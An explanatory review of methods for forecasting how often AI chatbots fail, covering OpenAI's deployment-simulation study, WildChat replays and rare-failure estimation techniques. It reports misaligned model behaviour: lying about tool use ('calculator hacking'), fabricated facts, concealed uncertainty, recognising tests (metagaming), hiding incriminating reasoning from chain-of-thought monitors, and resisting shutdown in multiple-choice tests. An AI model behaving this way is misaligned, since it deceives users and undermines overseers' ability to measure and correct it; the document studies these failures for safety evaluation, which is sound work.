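Before a release, a developer wants to know which failures will become more common. Over the launches of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, there were 13 cases in which one of the nine comparable failures became at least 1.5 times more or less common. Deployment simulation predicted the direction in 12 of them, and Challenging Prompts in 7. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports these results as 92% and 54% but leaves out that there were only 13 cases.

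Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts concern extremism. No model failed on any of those prompts, so the test predicted no change, and the researchers counted each tie as a miss. That is reasonable, since a test that every model passes can't reveal a change. Without the ties, simulation scores 9 of 10 and Challenging Prompts 7 of 10, and the two methods differ only on two cases of violent wrongdoing. Simulation's success on extremism is also fragile, because its estimates ranged from 0.7 to 1.9 per 100,000 turns, which would be about one to four responses in a sample of 200,000.

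The researchers selected the 13 cases by how much the real rate changed, but before release a developer knows only the forecast change. Williams and colleagues published rates for all 27 comparisons (nine categories at three launches), and simulation forecast a change of at least 1.5 times in 12 of them. The direction was right in 10 of those 12, but the real rate changed by that much in only 7. For example, the simulated rate of self-harm failures fell from 7.3 to 1.3 per 100,000 with GPT-5.2, while the real rate fell only from 5.5 to 5.0. A large forecast change is therefore a good reason to investigate, but it may greatly exaggerate the change users will experience.

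### How close the forecasts came

In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues compare rates of very different sizes by dividing the larger of the forecast and measured rates by the smaller. If the measured rate is 10 per 100,000, a forecast of 5 or 20 has an error of 2×. The median error was 1.5×, and the largest errors were roughly ten times that.

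The forecasts and measured rates also had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. This doesn't show that the forecasts were precise, because some failures are over 100 times as common as others, and even rough forecasts that put them in about the right order would correlate strongly.

The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 turns.

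| Failure | Measured rate for GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Measured rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools was very good, and would have shown a developer that this common failure was about to triple. The worst forecast was for *calculator hacking*, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was so far below GPT-5.2's rate that it implied calculator hacking would almost disappear, but it became three times as common. Williams and colleagues accept that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

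They had registered their hypotheses publicly before looking at any outcomes. The main one was that simulation would give more accurate forecasts than the previous model's rates. To score a forecast rate p against K failures in N turns, they used

score = −(K × log p + (N − K) × log(1 − p)) / N

A lower score is better because it means the observed number of failures was less surprising given the forecast. For each category, the researchers subtracted the simpler forecast's score from the simulation's score, then averaged the differences across categories. They then reversed the signs of the differences in every possible combination. The p-value is the share of combinations whose average favours simulation at least as much as the actual average does.

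The comparison with the previous model's rates gave no support for the main hypothesis (p = 0.66). Simulation did better in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. Common failures influence this average most, so the forecast for fabricated facts, which was only about 2.5 times too low, hurt the result more than the 21-fold error for calculator hacking. Simulation's gain in the category of lying about tools almost exactly offset its loss on fabricated facts.

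Williams and colleagues point out that simulation did better than a forecast of no change in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, compared with 3 of the other 9. This is partly because a forecast of no change will do well where rates changed little and badly where they changed a lot. The result still matters to a developer worried about sudden increases, but it doesn't replace the comparison across all 20 categories.

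The forecasts also changed during the study. The researchers filed the first set on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. They then made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. After seeing the outcomes, they found two errors. One had made the Challenging Prompts estimates too weak, and the other had put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which favoured simulation.

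| Version of the analysis | Better than the previous rate | p | Better than Challenging Prompts | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First forecasts, before release | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| Revised forecasts, before seeing outcomes | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| Final, with both errors corrected | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

The second hypothesis was that simulation would beat Challenging Prompts. The final p-value was 0.047, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, but the researchers say the result shouldn't be called confirmatory because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. The forecasts made before the release didn't clearly beat either alternative. Revising the forecasts was probably harmless, since nobody had seen the outcomes at that point, but it means the best forecasts came too late to inform the decision to release GPT-5.4.

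### Finding failures that nobody was tracking

Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and it is the only significant new kind of misaligned behaviour the researchers know of in the ChatGPT traffic they studied. When they later replayed older conversations through GPT-5.1, their automated search found it. The original logs could not have shown it, because the older model's replies didn't contain it. But the researchers already knew about calculator hacking, and it was fairly common, so this is only modest evidence that the search would find an unknown or rarer failure.

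A third hypothesis was that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misaligned behaviour in more than about 0.003% of ChatGPT turns. The researchers based this threshold on the sample size, assuming that their search would find any kind that appeared at least ten times in 700,000 conversations. A kind with a rate of 0.00286% would appear 20 times on average, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. If there were up to ten new kinds at least this common, the chance of missing any of them would be at most 5%.

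The search found nothing new in GPT-5.4's real conversations, as hypothesized. This result is less reassuring if the search can overlook a kind of failure with ten examples, and rediscovering one failure doesn't rule that out. Even if the search catches every such failure, a new one just below the threshold would occur about 86,000 times a day on a service with 3 billion messages a day.

OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure rates below 1 in 200,000 messages for failures already on the list. A failure at that rate would appear about once in a sample of 200,000 messages.

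### Where the errors come from

A forecast can be wrong because the replay differs from the live service, for example if a search tool returns different results. Williams and colleagues call this environment error. The forecast can also be wrong because people have different conversations with the new model than they had with the old one, which causes prefix error.

To separate the two, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own traffic through GPT-5.4. The model and the users' messages were the same as in real use, so any difference between the replayed and real rates came from the environment or from chance. They then compared this result with a replay of GPT-5.2's traffic through GPT-5.4, which differed only in the conversation prefixes.

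In a hypothetical example, a failure's real rate is 20 per 100,000. Replaying the new model's own traffic gives an estimate of 10, half the real rate, because of the replay environment. Replaying the old model's traffic gives 15, because the older prefixes raise the estimate by half. The two errors partly cancel out, so the final forecast is only 25% too low. A forecast can therefore be accurate by luck, and correcting only one error could make it worse.

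For GPT-5.4, most of the largest errors came from the environment. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5× instead of 21×. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated the responses with different software from ChatGPT's, a problem they say they have since fixed.

This is encouraging, because a developer can measure environment error before a launch by replaying the current model's traffic through the current model, but can't measure prefix error without conversations people haven't had yet. Prefix error was small between these four models, which people used in similar ways. The researchers warn that the result doesn't show how well the method would work after a large change in what a model can do. For example, if the cooking chatbot gained the ability to order groceries, last month's conversations would contain no grocery orders.

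Recent conversations may make better prefixes than older ones. In the typical category, failure rates varied more from week to week under the same model than between models, although the largest changes were between models. Some of the weekly variation may come from updates to ChatGPT's standing instructions, which confounds the comparison.

### Whether models recognise the replay as a test

A model can recognize that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. OpenAI reports that this has already influenced the results of some alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. A replayed conversation should contain fewer clues that the model is being tested, because a real user wrote the messages.

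Williams and colleagues measured this for GPT-5.2 in three ways. A separate copy of the model read each conversation and classified it as real traffic or a test. One monitor checked the chain of thought for signs that the model believed someone was testing its alignment. Another looked for *metagaming*, which is reasoning about how someone might grade or oversee the model.

| Source of the conversations | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
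|---|---|---|---|
| Real traffic | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed traffic | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| Four tests of ability | 98.9–100% | 0% | 0.8–29.1% |

Replayed conversations are much closer to real ones than the traditional tests are. However, the copy of GPT-5.2 seems to have judged conversations mostly by obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions. Some of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people trying out ChatGPT's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork. The first column therefore shows how much a conversation looks like a test, not whether the model behaved differently because of it.

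The comparison also leaves out Challenging Prompts, which come from real conversations too. OpenAI says that many of its tests use production traffic and don't have the problem of evaluation awareness, so evaluation awareness may explain little of the difference between the simulation and Challenging Prompts forecasts.

In this experiment, GPT-5.2 continued conversations from its own traffic, whereas in a real forecast a new model continues conversations in which an older model wrote the earlier replies. A capable model might detect that those replies don't sound like its own, and the experiment doesn't test for this.

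### Replaying work that involves tools

Conversations are harder to replay when the model can use tools. OpenAI's Codex, for instance, can read and edit files, run programs and contact other computers, sometimes making hundreds of tool calls in one task. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could cause the harm that the test is supposed to predict, such as deleting someone's work. Replaying the old tool results doesn't solve the problem, because the new model may open a file that the original model didn't.

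Williams and colleagues had another language model invent the result of each tool call in about 120,000 Codex tasks from OpenAI's own employees. To make the results realistic, they gave the simulating model the original conversation, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool calls and their results, and read-only access to network services. If the new model made the same call as the old one, it could get the same result, including any temporary error.

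A judge based on GPT-5.4 then compared pairs of real and simulated runs and tried to pick the real one. Without the extra information, it picked the simulated run 11.6% of the time. With all of it, it did so 49.5% of the time, about what guessing would give. The simulator also used GPT-5.4, and the researchers had spent eight rounds improving the simulator's and the judge's instructions, so a different judge might still detect a difference.

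Comparing failure rates gives more direct evidence. When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's Codex tasks through GPT-5.4, it showed misaligned behaviour at rates close to those in the real tasks, and OpenAI says the differences were "just about" within the margins of error. The researchers also used the method to forecast that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories. The tasks were employees' coding tasks, so the results don't show how well a simulator could imitate a changing web page or a customer's bank account.

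### WildChat as a public substitute

Outside researchers can't use ChatGPT's private logs, but they can replay conversations from WildChat, a public dataset. Williams and colleagues took 100,000 WildChat conversations and had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 write a new final response to each. The resulting estimates of failure rates were off from real ChatGPT rates by 2.44× on average, compared with 1.75× for estimates from recent production traffic. WildChat correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate of a given failure 63.9% of the time, which is better than the 50% from guessing but far from reliable.

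That is still a surprisingly good result for conversations that are two or three years old, but some errors were much larger than the average. In a companion analysis with two additional models, Sheahan and Carroll found that 95% of the WildChat estimates were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. An outsider could reasonably use WildChat to sort failures into common and rare ones, but not to distinguish a rate of 20 per 100,000 from one of 40.

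Outsiders usually can't read a model's full chain of thought either. When Williams and colleagues hid it from the judge, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from 2.5× to 3.1×, a difference that could be due to chance. Sheahan and Carroll found that hiding it mattered most for concealed uncertainty, where the error roughly tripled. This makes sense, since a judge that can't see the reasoning would struggle to tell whether the model was less certain than its answer suggested.

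WildChat did worst on six failures that Sheahan and Carroll associate with tools and longer tasks, such as false promises to work in the background and calculator hacking. The six also include fabricated facts and concealed uncertainty, which can easily occur in an ordinary chat. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large for these six as for the other categories. That is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6× for all eight kinds of misaligned behaviour, because the eight include these six and no error can be smaller than 1×. They may have calculated the 37 differently, so it is safer to conclude only that WildChat is much weaker for these failures.

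Sheahan and Carroll also compared companies by giving 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four developers. GPT-5.4 Thinking judged whether each response contained anything misaligned. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, the tool that tests models in invented high-stakes scenarios. The two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of these models in the same order.

One explanation is that a model's behaviour in everyday conversations helps predict its behaviour when the stakes are high. If so, replaying ordinary traffic could provide an early warning with few resources. The other explanation is that Petri's overall scores depend heavily on ordinary weaknesses, such as inventing facts or agreeing too readily. In that case, both methods mostly measure general quality, and their agreement is weak evidence about dangerous behaviour. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which explanation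 is right. Comparing WildChat results with Petri's scores for only its most serious scenarios would help to decide.

The judge might also have favoured OpenAI's models, since it comes from the same company. Replacing it with o3 hardly changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model.

### Forecasts in later system cards

OpenAI had already published estimates of this kind in the system cards for GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.5. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) called the method experimental and warned that its estimates were sometimes significantly biased.

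OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) presents the forecasts with more confidence. OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's traffic through GPT-5.6 Sol and compared the result with a simulation of GPT-5.5, so that errors common to both simulations would tend to cancel out. It expected GPT-5.6 Sol to produce about as much forbidden content overall as GPT-5.5. In the comparison, sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07% of turns, and bad responses about mental health fell from 0.03% to 0.02%. These were the only statistically significant changes, but OpenAI used a 10% significance level for each category and didn't adjust for testing several categories. With ten categories, chance alone would produce about one such result.

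The replay itself seems to have improved. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's own traffic, the median error was a factor of 1.2, and most of the larger errors were in rare categories where chance could explain them.

However, OpenAI didn't complete the final step for GPT-5.5, because it had changed the simulation so much since April that it couldn't fairly compare the earlier forecasts with the real rates. It promised to prioritize such checks in future. For harassment, OpenAI forecast 56 violations per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.5 in April and 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol in July, although it found no significant difference between the two models in this category. Most of the gap therefore probably comes from the change in method. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-5.6*, welcomes the attention to typical traffic but notes that many measurements in the card can't be compared with those in earlier ones.

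OpenAI hasn't used the forecasts consistently since then. The contents list of its August update on GPT-5.6 includes Challenging Prompts under forbidden content but no entry for forecasts. OpenAI's September *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation with more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags as GPT-5.6 Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour. Its section on safe responses gives results for Challenging Prompts but no forecast for ChatGPT traffic.

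OpenAI also found that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal incriminating information in its chain of thought. This could affect future forecasts, because several of the judges need the chain of thought to recognise dishonesty. If a new model's chain of thought reveals less, its measured rate of fabricated facts could fall even if it fabricates just as many.

All of these results come from OpenAI, which designed the method, ran the models and holds the logs. Outside researchers can replay WildChat through any model they can access, but they can't check the resulting rates against ChatGPT's traffic. Another company could repeat the full test on its own chatbot by publishing its forecasts before a release and the measured rates a few weeks later.

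## Estimating failures too rare to appear in a sample

Replaying past traffic can't measure a failure that occurs less than about once in 200,000 messages. Reading logs has a similar limit. If 100,000 messages contain no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 100,000, by the rule of three. To estimate rarer failures, researchers use information that a simple count leaves out, such as how likely the model was to fail on an input even when its reply was fine.

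### Rare inputs and rare responses

A failure rate of one in a million messages can arise in two ways. One message in a million might ask how to can green beans at home, and the cooking chatbot might always answer with instructions that risk botulism. Or every message might have a one-in-a-million chance of getting a dangerous reply. In the first case, a tester who asks about canning green beans will see the failure on the first try, but testers may never think to ask. In the second, any message will do, but the tester would have to collect about a million replies. Many failures are rare in both ways. For example, a question might make up one message in 1,000 and get a dangerous answer one time in 1,000.

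The elicitation probability of an input x, written p(x), measures only how often the failure occurs in responses to x. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) combines these probabilities to estimate the risk across a whole deployment.

If n users each send one input and get one response, the formula for repeated attempts becomes

chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p(x₁)) × (1 − p(x₂)) × … × (1 − p(xₙ))

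If 9,999 of 10,000 questions each have an elicitation probability of 1 in 100,000 and the other has 10%, the expected number of failures is about 0.2, and the chance of at least one is about 19%. At a hundred times the traffic with the same mix, the expected number is 20, and at least one failure is practically certain. Half of the expected failures in the original set come from the 10% question, and a tester who draws 1,000 of the original 10,000 questions at random has a 90% chance of missing it.

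### Forecasting the worst input

Jones and colleagues use a small test to predict how bad the worst input in a much larger deployment will be. The tester draws inputs from the same source as the deployment's and measures an elicitation probability for each, even if none of the responses she has seen failed. She converts each probability to a score:

score = −log(−log p)

The logarithms are natural ones. The score rises with p, and any score converts back to a valid probability, however far she extrapolates. She then ranks the scores. In a test of m inputs, she assumes that a share 1/(m + 1) of all inputs would beat the highest score, 2/(m + 1) the second highest, and so on. Writing S for that share, she fits a straight line to the ten highest scores:

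log S = a × score + b

In a deployment of n inputs, the worst one should be at about the level that one input in n reaches. Setting S to 1/n gives the forecast:

forecast score = −(log n + b) / a

(Jones and colleagues print this formula with the sign of b reversed, apparently by mistake.)

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in big samples, gives a reason to expect a straight line. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three patterns. In one, the Gumbel pattern, log S falls in a straight line as the score rises. Jones and colleagues assume that elicitation scores follow this pattern and check the assumption by testing the forecasts.

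In an invented test of 1,000 inputs, the highest elicitation probability is 1 in 1,000, the tenth highest is 1 in 10,000, and the others lie on the line between them. The fit gives a ≈ −8.0 and b ≈ −22.4. For 100,000 inputs, log n is about 11.5, so the forecast score is about −1.36, or a probability of about 2%.

| Number of inputs | Highest elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
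| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 178 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 49 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 18 | Forecast |

Each tenfold increase in the number of inputs multiplies the exponent of the highest failure rate by three quarters, so the rate rises from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³, then to 10⁻²·²⁵, and so on. No input in the test failed more than once in 1,000 tries, yet the tester would expect a million inputs to include one that fails about once in 18 tries.

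### How accurate the forecasts were

In the main experiment, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 requests for information about each of 19 dangerous substances. They tested two older Claude models and the versions of both from before safety training. They calculated the probability of one specific harmful sentence from the models' token probabilities, the chances a model assigns to each possible next piece of text, because this was faster than sampling responses. They then used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

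The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time. Low forecasts are more dangerous than high ones because they could lead a developer to think a model is safe to release.

The average forecast was off by 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of the forecasts were off by at most one power of ten, the rest must have been off by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average, a factor of more than 3,000. Many of these probabilities were so small that even a large relative error would make little practical difference.

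A company may find it more useful to know how many inputs are bad than how bad the worst one is. Jones and colleagues also forecast the share of inputs whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold, such as 50%, when that share was too small for the test to measure. These forecasts were off by a factor of about six or seven on average, compared with 2,000 or more for forecasts using the bell curve.

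In another experiment, closer to ordinary use, a model wrote 100,000 sets of standing instructions for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. The researchers measured how often each assistant chose a misaligned answer to multiple-choice questions, such as resisting a temporary shutdown. Forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 5 percentage points on average. In the cases that matter most, where no instructions in the test had raised the probability above 50%, the average error was 14 points, only slightly better than the 18 points for the bell-curve forecasts.

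Measuring elicitation probabilities requires much more compute when a failure can take many forms. To find out how often Claude 3.5 Haiku gave useful instructions in any wording, the researchers sampled at least 100 responses to each of 10,000 requests. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed 50%. But with 100 responses per input, they can't distinguish an input that fails once in 10,000 tries from one that never fails, so this approach works only if the ten worst inputs fail fairly often.

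### Why a forecast can be too high or too low

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) traces the errors to several causes, one of which usually makes the forecast too high. The method assumes that about one input in 1,000 would beat the highest of 1,000 scores. The true share varies from sample to sample, and its average on a logarithmic scale is about one in 1,780. For the tenth-highest score, the same average is one in 105, close to the assumed one in 100. The ten highest scores therefore span a wider range of rarity than the method assumes, so scores seem to climb too quickly as inputs get rarer. Assuming different shares can remove this bias, but the random error remains.

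The true relationship may also curve. The straight line will overestimate the highest scores among rarer inputs if they level off, and underestimate them if they rise faster.

The most serious error for everyday use occurs when the test misses a rare kind of message that often makes the chatbot fail. Suppose that one message in 10,000 is about home canning and that the chatbot's advice on it is dangerous half the time. A test of 1,000 messages has a 90% chance of including no canning messages. The tester then fits the line to other messages and forecasts that, among 100,000 messages, the one most likely to cause a failure has a 1 in 49 chance of doing so. In fact, about ten of the 100,000 will be about canning, each with a 50% chance of failure. A better formula wouldn't help, because the scores of ordinary messages contain no information about canning.

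*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (2026), apparently an earlier version of the same work, calls the usual overestimate the "safety-favorable direction" and says that a missing kind of input can turn it into an underestimate. A developer therefore can't treat the overestimate as a safety margin unless the test covers every important kind of input. The Good-Turing estimate can show roughly how much traffic is of kinds missing from the sample, but not how often the chatbot fails on them.

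Schwarzer and Niekum also tested the forecast on WildChat prompts labeled as toxic. They measured the probability that a model's response would begin with an offensive word, and the forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven models. In an example they picked to show a large error, they used 250 prompts to make a forecast for 2,050 others, only about eight times as many, and the forecast for the small model Qwen3-0.6B was too low by a factor of about 60. The prompts were real but unusually hostile, so the experiment doesn't show how often forecasts for ordinary questions would be too low.

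Their proposed remedy is to train the model until the forecast becomes accurate. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared error about 60-fold, so a typical error shrank by a factor of nearly eight. A gentler form of training on the toxic prompts reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2. But they tested the trained models only on kinds of input included in the training. A developer who has never thought of canning questions can't train for them. A model could also learn to lower its measured risk without becoming safer.

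### Importance sampling

When a failure is a rare response to a known input, a tester can estimate how often it occurs from another version of the model that fails more often. *Importance sampling* uses responses from that version and reduces the weight of each failure to reflect how unlikely the original model was to produce it:

estimate = (1/k) × the sum, over the failing responses, of (probability under the original model ÷ probability under the altered model)

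Here k is the total number of responses from the altered version, including those that don't fail. In the invented example below, the cooking chatbot has two dangerous answers to one message about chicken.

| Response | Probability, original | Probability, altered | Weight | Expected number in 1,000 altered responses | Total weight counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Three to four days" | 9 in 100,000 | 15% | 0.0006 | 150 | 0.09 |
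| "Until it smells bad" | 1 in 100,000 | 5% | 0.0002 | 50 | 0.01 |
| Safe answers | 99.99% | 80% | 1.25 | 800 | 0 |

The failures have a total weight of 0.10. Dividing by 1,000 gives an estimate of 0.0001, which matches the original chatbot's true elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000. The standard error is about 7% of the estimate. The tester would need about 2 million responses from the original chatbot alone to get the same precision.

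In practice, the savings are much smaller, because a dangerous answer can be worded in many ways, each with a very different weight. If a few heavily weighted responses dominate the total, the estimate varies widely from one batch to the next. The altered version therefore has to fail often while still writing much like the original.

Angell and colleagues tested the method on two everyday failures, sycophancy and hallucination. For each, they used 20 harmless but leading questions and two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, with a larger model as the judge. The method needed about 5% as many responses as direct sampling. It was never less accurate than direct sampling with the same number of responses, and its advantage was greater for sycophancy, the rarer failure on these questions.

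Angell and colleagues chose questions that produced the failures often enough to check by direct sampling. They say that a typical harmless prompt has a negligible chance of producing either failure. The experiment therefore shows the method can save work on leading questions, but the measured rates don't apply to ordinary conversations.

### The effect of harmless rewording

Reducing the computation needed for each estimate made it practical to compare many wordings of the same request. Angell and colleagues had a model write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests, none intended to get around the models' safeguards. The probability of a harmful response often changed by several powers of ten between wordings. In one example, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability rose from about 1 in 7 million to 1 in 700 when the request was reworded to ask for "strategies" and to say "on account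 of" instead of "because of".

The example compares the original with the worst of 25 paraphrases, so it shows how large the effect can be rather than its typical size. Some other paraphrases also changed the meaning slightly. The estimate of 1 in 7 million depends entirely on the reweighting, since 10,000 direct samples were far too few to check it. Probabilities near 1 in 700 are much easier to check, and direct sampling confirmed that the paraphrases with the highest estimates produced harmful responses sooner.

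The experiment used harmful requests, so everyday questions may be less sensitive to wording. If they are similarly sensitive, an estimate for one wording is a poor guide to how often users encounter the failure. For example, if 999 people in 1,000 use a wording that fails once in 7 million tries and the other person uses one that fails once in 700, about 91% of failures would come from the rare wording.

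Angell and colleagues also used their estimates to predict the worst case among unseen requests, and the predictions were close. However, they split the paraphrases at random, using 30% to make the predictions and 70% to check them. With 25 paraphrases of each request, nearly every request must have appeared in both groups. The result therefore shows that the method can predict the risk of new wordings of familiar requests, but doesn't test it on new kinds of request.

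### Five-nines reliability

A tester can also apply importance sampling to the inputs, by more often choosing inputs that are likely to fail and then correcting the estimate for that choice. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) do this with school maths problems in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*. "Five nines" means 99.999% correct, or one failure in 100,000. Measuring that failure rate to within about 10% by uniform sampling takes around 10 million problems.

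The researchers made about 100,000 versions of each of nine problem templates by varying the names and numbers. The failures clustered on a few values. In a problem about juggling, for example, 82% of the failures by gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7.

The program starts by choosing all values equally often. After each batch, it raises the probability of the values that appeared in problems the model got wrong. After ten rounds, the new sampling distribution favours difficult problems. Each failure then gets a weight equal to the problem's original probability divided by its new one. If a value should appear in 5% of problems but the program now draws it 50% of the time, a failure with that value counts one tenth as much, all else being equal.

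In the best case, this method needed 156 times fewer problems than uniform sampling to reach the same precision. That was for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template, when the researchers took the majority answer from 16 tries. When they took the majority from four tries on the same template, the method needed almost as many problems as uniform sampling. Taking a majority removes occasional slips and leaves the problems that the model consistently gets wrong, which are easier for the program to find. But a chatbot user normally gets one answer, so these failure rates leave out many of the random errors that users would see.

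The method revealed differences that ordinary benchmark scores would not show. On one template, gpt-oss-20b failed on 0.025% of problems and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 0.061%, although both were more than 99.9% correct. Both rates are well above 1 in 100,000. When a model never failed, Kim and colleagues could report only an upper limit on its failure rate, about 1 in 190,000.

A company could build similar templates for its chatbot by varying the food, the storage method and whether the user says the meat is raw. To apply the correction, it would need to know what share of real messages has each combination. In the maths experiment, the researchers could simply define every version as equally likely.

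The program also needs at least one failure before it can learn where to look. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) proposed a method that needs none. It models how signals inside the network vary and uses that model to estimate how often a dangerous combination would occur. For instance, if a failure required 20 independent signals that are each active 1% of the time, its probability would be (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, which is far too small to measure by sampling. Real signals may not be independent, in which case this figure would be badly wrong. At the time, the Center's experiments had not done better than importance sampling.

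### Extrapolating between two models

A tester can estimate a rare failure rate by measuring how the rate changes between two models and extending the trend. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) describes a method of this kind by Pernice and Aranguri, called *logit-path extrapolation*. Logits are the numbers a model calculates for each possible next piece of text before converting them to probabilities. The tester creates a series of versions between the model of interest and a less safe one, then measures the failure rate in the versions that fail often enough to measure. The tester fits a line to the logarithms of those rates and extends it to the model of interest.

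If the failure rate is 10% at setting 4, 1% at setting 3 and 0.1% at setting 2, extending the line gives 0.01% at setting 1 and 0.001% at setting 0, the original model. A few thousand responses can then be enough to estimate the rate of a failure that occurs once in 100,000 responses. The estimate's accuracy depends on the line staying straight, which no mathematical result guarantees.

Some forms of failure may not become more common in the less safe versions. For example, the original chatbot might say "three to four days" once in 500,000 responses and "until it smells bad" once in 50,000. If only the first answer becomes common in the less safe versions, the tester will fit the line to that answer and might estimate a failure rate of 1 in 500,000. The true rate, counting both answers, is 11 times higher. Importance sampling has the same weakness, because a tester can't reweight an answer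 that never appears in the batch.

### Amplify, locate, estimate

Reichherzer and colleagues published a related method, ALE, in October 2026. It estimates how often a model fails before and after extra training meant to make the failure rarer. In one example, a coding task, the model has to compare two secret tokens safely. The model fails if it writes an ordinary equality test, because the time that test takes can reveal information about them. Two thousand responses from each version of the model usually contained no failures, and measuring both rates directly took a few hundred thousand responses.

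In the "amplify" step, the researchers use the difference between the two versions to create others that fail more often. In the "locate" step, they choose which of these to measure. They generate responses at many settings and, without having to judge the responses, calculate how far the token probabilities have moved from those of the model before the extra training. This roughly shows how the failure rate rises, so they can find a setting where failures are common but the rise hasn't begun to level off.

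In the "estimate" step, they label about 1,000 responses at that one setting. These give both the failure rate and its slope, which is how quickly the logarithm of the rate changes with the setting:

rate at target setting = rate at measured setting × e^(slope × (target setting − measured setting))

To estimate the slope, the researchers calculate how quickly the log-probability of each failing response would rise with the setting, then average the results. This works because the failure rate is the sum of the probabilities of all failing responses, so its relative growth is a weighted average of theirs. If 10% of responses fail at setting 4 and the slope is 2.3, the estimated failure rate at setting 0 is 10% × e^(−9.2), or about 1 in 100,000.

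Reichherzer and colleagues compared 41 such estimates with direct counts, for failure rates as low as about 1 in 100,000, and found that 37 were within a factor of three. Importance sampling with a carefully chosen altered model was slightly more accurate on short pieces of code, but needed about four times as many labelled responses.

On longer code, where failures took several forms, the methods sometimes disagreed widely. The table shows some of these results. "Coverage" is the share of directly counted failures whose form also appeared in ALE's batch. The last two columns give each estimate divided by the directly measured rate, so 1 is a perfect estimate.

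| Coverage | Directly measured rate | ALE | Importance sampling on the same batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.2 in 10,000 | 1.31 | 0.013 |
| 12% | 0.8 in 10,000 | 0.12 | 0.041 |
| 61% | 11 in 10,000 | 1.26 | 4.56 |
| 90% | 39 in 10,000 | 5.03 | 1.32 |
| 97% | 1.9 in 10,000 | 1.88 | 1.08 |

With no coverage, importance sampling gave an estimate nearly 80 times too low, while ALE's was close. ALE's accuracy there looks partly lucky. The reweighted estimate suggests that the forms in the batch account for only about 1% of the real failures. ALE seems to have overestimated the failure rate from those forms about a hundredfold, which happened to match the total rate, though most of that came from forms outside the batch. In the second row, ALE's estimate was eight times too low.

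A tester who needed these methods would have no direct count from which to calculate the coverage. Reichherzer and colleagues use the importance-sampling estimate as a cross-check. A large gap between the two estimates is a warning, but it doesn't show which is closer to the truth.

### From test estimates to a real chatbot

Most of these experiments used small models, often ones that anyone can download. Jones and colleagues could test Claude partly because most of them worked at Anthropic. Kim and colleagues' method needs only a model's answers, but importance sampling, logit-path extrapolation and ALE all need token probabilities from two versions of a model, which outsiders usually can't get for a commercial chatbot.

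Angell and colleagues did not test conversations of several turns or models that reason before answering. Their formula can cover both, but conversations of several turns require a simulator for the user's later messages. In longer responses, each weight is also a product of more token probabilities, which would tend to make the weights more uneven and the estimate less stable.

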